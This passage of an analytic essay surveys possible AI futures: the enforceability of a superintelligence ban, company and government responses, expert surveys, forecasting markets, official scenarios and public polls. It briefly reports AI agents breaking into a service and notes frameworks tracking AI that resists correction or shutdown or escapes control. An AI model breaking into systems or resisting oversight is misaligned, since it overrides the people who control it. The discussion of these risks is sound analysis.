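Improvements in training methods matter much more for a permanent ban than for a pause. Suppose restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2. An 81-fold gain would then take about 24 years instead of four. That could give researchers enough time to make real progress on alignment, but a permanent ban would still become hard to enforce within a generation unless inspectors monitored ever smaller computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor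 home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Enforcing a permanent ban might then require a surveillance state or an AI gatekeeper.

Even the early stages would be intrusive, because states would track researchers and forbid some of their work. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear publications, and that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a good answer for someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but someone who expects progress to stall anyway would have no reason to accept the inspections.

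### How companies and governments have responded

Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. That September, Dario Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title. He asked companies to give independent evaluators nearly employee-level access, democratic governments to help set the pace of AI, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

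Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he thinks people can build it safely. He wants to slow development instead. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), his proposed law would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would let officials halt the training of a model that lacked adequate safeguards.

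Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and began testing a 14-day version of the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. It concedes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in the legal documents for its stock-market listing. The objection is still a good one, and it would be much more serious between rival states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but complains that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence with inadequate standards.

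On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* promised that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI wants to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, relying partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. An AI somewhat better than the best humans at everything could satisfy such limits, so the plan would restrict superintelligence rather than rule it out.

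Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry in November to question its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

Governments have been less willing. President Trump said in September that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, that Congress is divided, and that China follows its own approach to AI governance. Garekar thinks major legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued a week later that governments should prohibit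 superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

There has been some movement, though nothing that obliges anyone to stop training. World leaders at the United Nations called that month for restraint in the race, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, replied that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they promised in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027. Auditors and hotlines could help a later treaty by getting companies and governments used to being checked.

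### Giving up technology, or losing it

In Tegmark's reversion scenario, people prevent superintelligence by giving up modern industry as well as AI. Hardly anyone predicts it. Factory-made fertiliser helps feed about half of the world's 8 billion people, so abandoning industry quickly would cause mass starvation. Any country that kept its technology would also dominate those that didn't. Japan, for example, limited contact with foreigners for more than two centuries, but American warships forced it to open in the 1850s.

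The Amish are a poor model for the whole world. They judge technologies one at a time and accept some of them, and they live in countries whose armies and hospitals use the ones they reject. Applied to AI, their method would lead to a ban on one technology, not a return to farming. Reversion is still listed among possible futures because it is the most extreme form of refusal. It would become relevant if states found that they couldn't prevent superintelligence without giving up advanced computers.

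Self-destruction has more plausible causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease, but it is still an unusual forecast. The disaster would have to kill everyone or leave survivors who could never rebuild, and it would have to happen before superintelligence arrived. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year. If superintelligence is ten years away, the chance that the disaster comes first is about 1%. If a treaty postpones superintelligence for a century, it is

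1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or 9.5%, nearly as high as the 10% chance of extinction from AI that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

A world without superintelligence could still be destroyed by war or disease, so self-destruction belongs on the lists of possible futures. That risk is an argument against a very long pause only if superintelligence would protect people from those dangers and an extra century would do little to make superintelligence safer. Governments can reduce the dangers without superintelligence by cutting nuclear arsenals or controlling who can order dangerous DNA. They may need to do so anyway, since an AI far short of superintelligence could help someone design a disease.

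## What surveys, forecasts and official documents say about each future

Most surveys about AI risk ask how likely a catastrophe is, but not which catastrophe people have in mind. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked about the scenarios themselves. They wrote to 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of five explanations was:

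- Superintelligence: a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking AIs: training accidentally produces many AIs that want influence, and people die out or lose all of theirs.
- Easily measured goals: AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- War: AI leads to a war between humans, or makes one much worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
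- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause it, outside such a war.

The median answers were almost equal across the scenarios, at 10% to 12.5% each, with 20% for "other scenarios". But the researchers disagreed strongly. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of them gave 5% or less and another quarter gave 20% or more. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher. Averages hide this kind of disagreement. If one person gives war 70% and misuse 10%, and another does the reverse, both scenarios average 40%, though neither person gave that answer.

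The respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty). The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AIs cause the loss, so even specialists in AI safety thought war, misuse or something else was about as likely to be the cause.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned readers to treat the results with caution, partly because the scenarios overlapped. They defined a catastrophe "due to AI" as one that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. That definition includes a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, but respondents may not have read it that way. The percentages also assume that a catastrophe happens. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, a scenario with a 12% share has an overall probability of 1.2%.

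*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the closest recent equivalent. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On current trends, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

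1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85,

or 85%. But GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers advise against combining the figures, because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several of them.

The study also uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe than Clarke and his colleagues did. More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses is enough, so a disaster as expensive as Hurricane Katrina would qualify. When the experts named their top three concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 21.6% dangerous capabilities, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Dangerous capabilities include self-improvement and persuasion, which could cause harm through misuse or misalignment. The study gives a good picture of what experts want governments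 to deal with first, but it can't show how likely they think a takeover is.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known surveys of people who build AI. For its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. It asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

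AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited almost 20,000 researchers, that about 10% responded, and that 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median that much.

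The range of answers matters more than either figure. The middle half ran from 1% to 25%, and Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. That goes slightly too far, because about half of the researchers gave at least 10%, so a large share of them consider the danger serious, even if they disagree about its size.

The question combines extinction and disempowerment, so the answers don't show which one respondents have in mind. Someone could answer 20% while thinking of AI killing everyone, AI keeping people in a zoo, or people gradually losing their influence.

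Another part of the survey comes closer to separating the scenarios. It asked how much concern various developments deserve over the next 30 years, and Portfolio gives the share of researchers who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Development | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
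| AI gives dangerous groups powerful tools, helps authoritarian rulers control people, or increases inequality | 69–72% each |
| A powerful AI has badly chosen goals | 46% |

Researchers are considerably more worried about authoritarian rulers using AI than about AI that pursues the wrong goals. But their level of concern doesn't show how likely they think either outcome is, and the question about authoritarian rulers didn't cover whether those rulers would stay in power for ever. A researcher could be very worried about surveillance in the 2030s and still think permanent dictatorship is nearly impossible.

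On the whole, researchers are more hopeful than these figures suggest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of those surveyed in 2023 thought AI that outperforms people at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked a different, randomly chosen group of researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for disasters with any AI-related cause. The narrower event can't be more likely, because every disaster caused by a loss of control over AI is also a disaster caused by AI. Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake in forecasts about Poland, and the explanation is probably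 the same, that a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that researchers' typical estimate of the chance of disaster stayed at 5% when the question was limited to the next 100 years. Either they expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the time limit. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% put the chance above 10%. When researchers had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 38% gave the worst outcome at least 10%. They seem to give bad outcomes a slightly lower probability when they also have to assign one to good outcomes.

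Dates are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes a similar gap in the 2023 survey to the time businesses take to adopt new technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because the survey asked when occupations could be automated, not when they would be. An occupation consists of tasks, so a difference of 56 years is hard to defend. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know what causes it.

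The widest gap is between AI Impacts' results and those of a team at University College London. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of them, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, 4.0% alignment or control and 1.0% disempowerment, so at most 8.4% mentioned any of these three.

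Both surveys can be right. Suppose every researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity and a 90% chance that it will spread misinformation next year. If they all name the more likely problem as their greatest worry, nobody will mention extinction, even though the median estimate of its probability is 10%. Karanam calls her results a corrective to media hype about existential risk. They show that extinction isn't the first thing most researchers think of, but they don't show that researchers consider it unlikely.

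Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the opposite complaint about AI Impacts, that its wording promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse. The worry is reasonable, since a researcher who has never thought about extinction may put down 5% simply because 0% seems overconfident. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Open questions are also biased, because people tend to answer them with whatever has been in the news. The question about degrees of concern is a useful compromise because it mentions many dangers without asking anyone to invent a probability, and 46% is much higher than 3.4%.

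### Who answers

Who is surveyed can matter as much as how the question is worded. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience almost the same question as AI Impacts, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to the audience having chosen to attend.

AI Impacts has a subtler version of this problem. It finds researchers through their publications, but the leading AI companies now publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented in its sample. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found that those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than those at the companies. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work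 on something they believe in, and many own shares in their employers.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 to find the reasons behind such disagreements. He found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an AI reasons to seek power. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas, which Field takes as a reason to explain the concepts better. But they may know less because they were less worried to begin with, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

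Newer surveys of researchers are small. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. Even with a random sample, a survey of 103 people could easily be off by ten percentage points.

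For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer matches that of the latest survey of researchers. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk warns, the models' answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published surveys of experts.

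### Forecasts for the five worlds

Aaronson and Barak's five worlds are the only well-known list of scenarios for which large groups have made forecasts. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) combines 245 people's predictions about which world will be real by 2050. The two other forecasts, *Which AI future will we get?* and *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, are on Manifold, where people bet play money. Both run until 2150, and each has had about 70 or 80 traders.

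| World | Metaculus, October 2025 | *Which AI future*, May 2025 | *Which Scott Aaronson AI world*, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 7–18% | 6% | 10% |
| Futurama | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 26% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 18% | 19% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 7–18% | 30% | 7% |

(Metaculus displayed only its three leading worlds. The other two shared the remaining 25.5%, and neither could be above Singularia's 18.3%, so each had to be at least 7.2%.)

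All three give Futurama about a third, but they differ greatly on extinction. The two Manifold markets use the same definitions and the same end date, yet one put extinction at 30% and the other at 7%. Some of the difference may come from the seven months between the two readings. But when real money is at stake and a bet pays out soon, traders remove such gaps by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. Here they have almost no reason to. Suppose you are sure that the true chance is 30%, and you buy a share for 7 cents that pays $1 in 2150 if AI causes extinction. On average you would get back 30 cents after about 125 years, a return of

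(30 ÷ 7)^(1/125) − 1 ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2% a year. You also couldn't collect, because you would be extinct. A trader who cares only about winning should therefore sell extinction at any price above zero.

It is also unclear who would decide the result. One market relies on the opinions of Manifold's moderators in 2150. The creator of the other calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide when he settles it. Traders could then profit by guessing what other traders will think instead of what will happen. Even honest judges might disagree, since Aaronson and Barak accept that people may differ over whether a future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

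Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy more carefully, but they can't reward a correct forecast of extinction either. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. As with Carlsmith's premises, the disagreement is mostly about what happens after capable AI arrives. The superforecasters' lower estimate doesn't seem to come from expecting AI to improve slowly. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

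The same institute runs LEAP, a long-term panel of experts, which considered scenarios for progress by 2030. The institute first reported that the experts gave the "rapid" scenario a 23% chance. Critics noticed that the question hadn't asked for this, and, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert could give that answer either because they were certain the panel would split 23 to 77 or because they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid". The panel could also choose a scenario as the closest match even if it described 2030 poorly.

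All these forecasts include a guess about how people will respond. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably assume governments will restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. A low estimate of the risk that depends on this assumption is not an argument against restrictions, just as a low number of house fires is not an argument against fire regulations.

### The futures that governments and companies plan for

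The nearest thing to an official international view is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support. Its 2026 edition covers malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and weaker human autonomy. In February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Bengio and his co-authors judged that existing AI wasn't capable enough to escape human control for good, though it was improving in relevant ways. They noted that experts disagreed about how likely such an escape was.

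Official bodies have also written scenarios, usually for 2030. The UK Government Office for Science drew up five around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit:

- Highly capable AI agents cause harm that nobody predicted.
- Companies automate many jobs, and the public turns against AI.
- Many different groups misuse moderately capable AI in a "Wild West".
- Very general AI spreads through the economy before anyone can test it fully.
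- AI disappoints.

In a separate paper on risks, the office concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since published a simpler set of scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

The Centre for Future Generations gives each of its five scenarios two endings, which helps separate how capable AI becomes from how well things go. If AI plateaus, investors may lose their money while everyone else gets cheap, useful software. In the other ending, one last breakthrough leads a company to release a capable model for anyone to download. A research collective then gets past its safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions against shops, delivery networks and local governments. In one ending of "Big AI", the few companies that dominate become too powerful for even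 governments to challenge. The Centre considers a future without much disruption unlikely, because existing AI could change a great deal once people adopt it.

All three sets of scenarios include a stall in AI progress, despite the lack of evidence that one has begun. A government deciding whether to build data centres or retrain workers needs to know whether its plan would still make sense if AI fell short of expectations, so including a stall doesn't mean forecasting one.

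Neither the British nor the OECD scenarios include a benevolent AI dictator, a hidden protector, a human zoo, uploads or machine successors, mainly because of their time limit. Most of those futures require superintelligence followed by a long period of its rule, which a scenario ending in 2030 can't cover. Officials also choose scenarios that a ministry can prepare for, and no ministry is responsible for dealing with AI rulers. Since these futures are missing because they are of little use to planners, their absence is weak evidence about whether they will happen.

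AI companies plan for dangerous abilities rather than for whole futures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches a set level in one of them, the company has to add safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also covers harmful manipulation and AI that might resist correction or shutdown. These abilities could lead to several of the disasters on the lists, including misuse and takeover. Neither document has a category for AI that helps its owners seize power, even though experts in the Delphi study ranked power centralisation among their greatest concerns. Gradual disempowerment is also missing, and would be hard to add because it could come from millions of harmless uses of AI rather than from any single dangerous ability.

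### What the public expects and what it wants

Many people now take the possibility of extinction by AI seriously. In mid-September 2026, a Public First poll for Politico surveyed more than 2,000 people each in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and an average of 12% thought this almost certain. The poll took place during weeks of alarming news about AI, so concern may have been unusually high. The answer options also used words instead of numbers, and a "moderate" risk could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another.

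The American public is less optimistic than experts about AI in general. According to Portfolio, a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The Future of Life Institute's 2017 poll on Tegmark's scenarios asked people which future they wanted, not which they expected, and its later polls deal with policy. In its autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but other pollsters have found similar attitudes.

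In the six-country poll, between 45% and 51% wanted to pause development because AI was already advanced enough, while between 31% and 40% wanted to continue for the sake of the benefits. *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză* (Dima, 2026) reports that in several countries many people would accept falling behind others if it made AI safer. American supporters of Donald Trump were more divided. They preferred a pause by 44% to 40%, but nearly half thought the United States should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks.

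Support for a ban depends on what people think they are banning. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports on a September 2026 Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, so the poll can't show how many people want the ban by itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results are compatible if voters think a ban on superintelligence would leave them the AI they already use.

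AI researchers are less united than the public about the pace of development. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower progress. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Many of them evidently think the danger is real and should be addressed by understanding AI better rather than by delaying its development.
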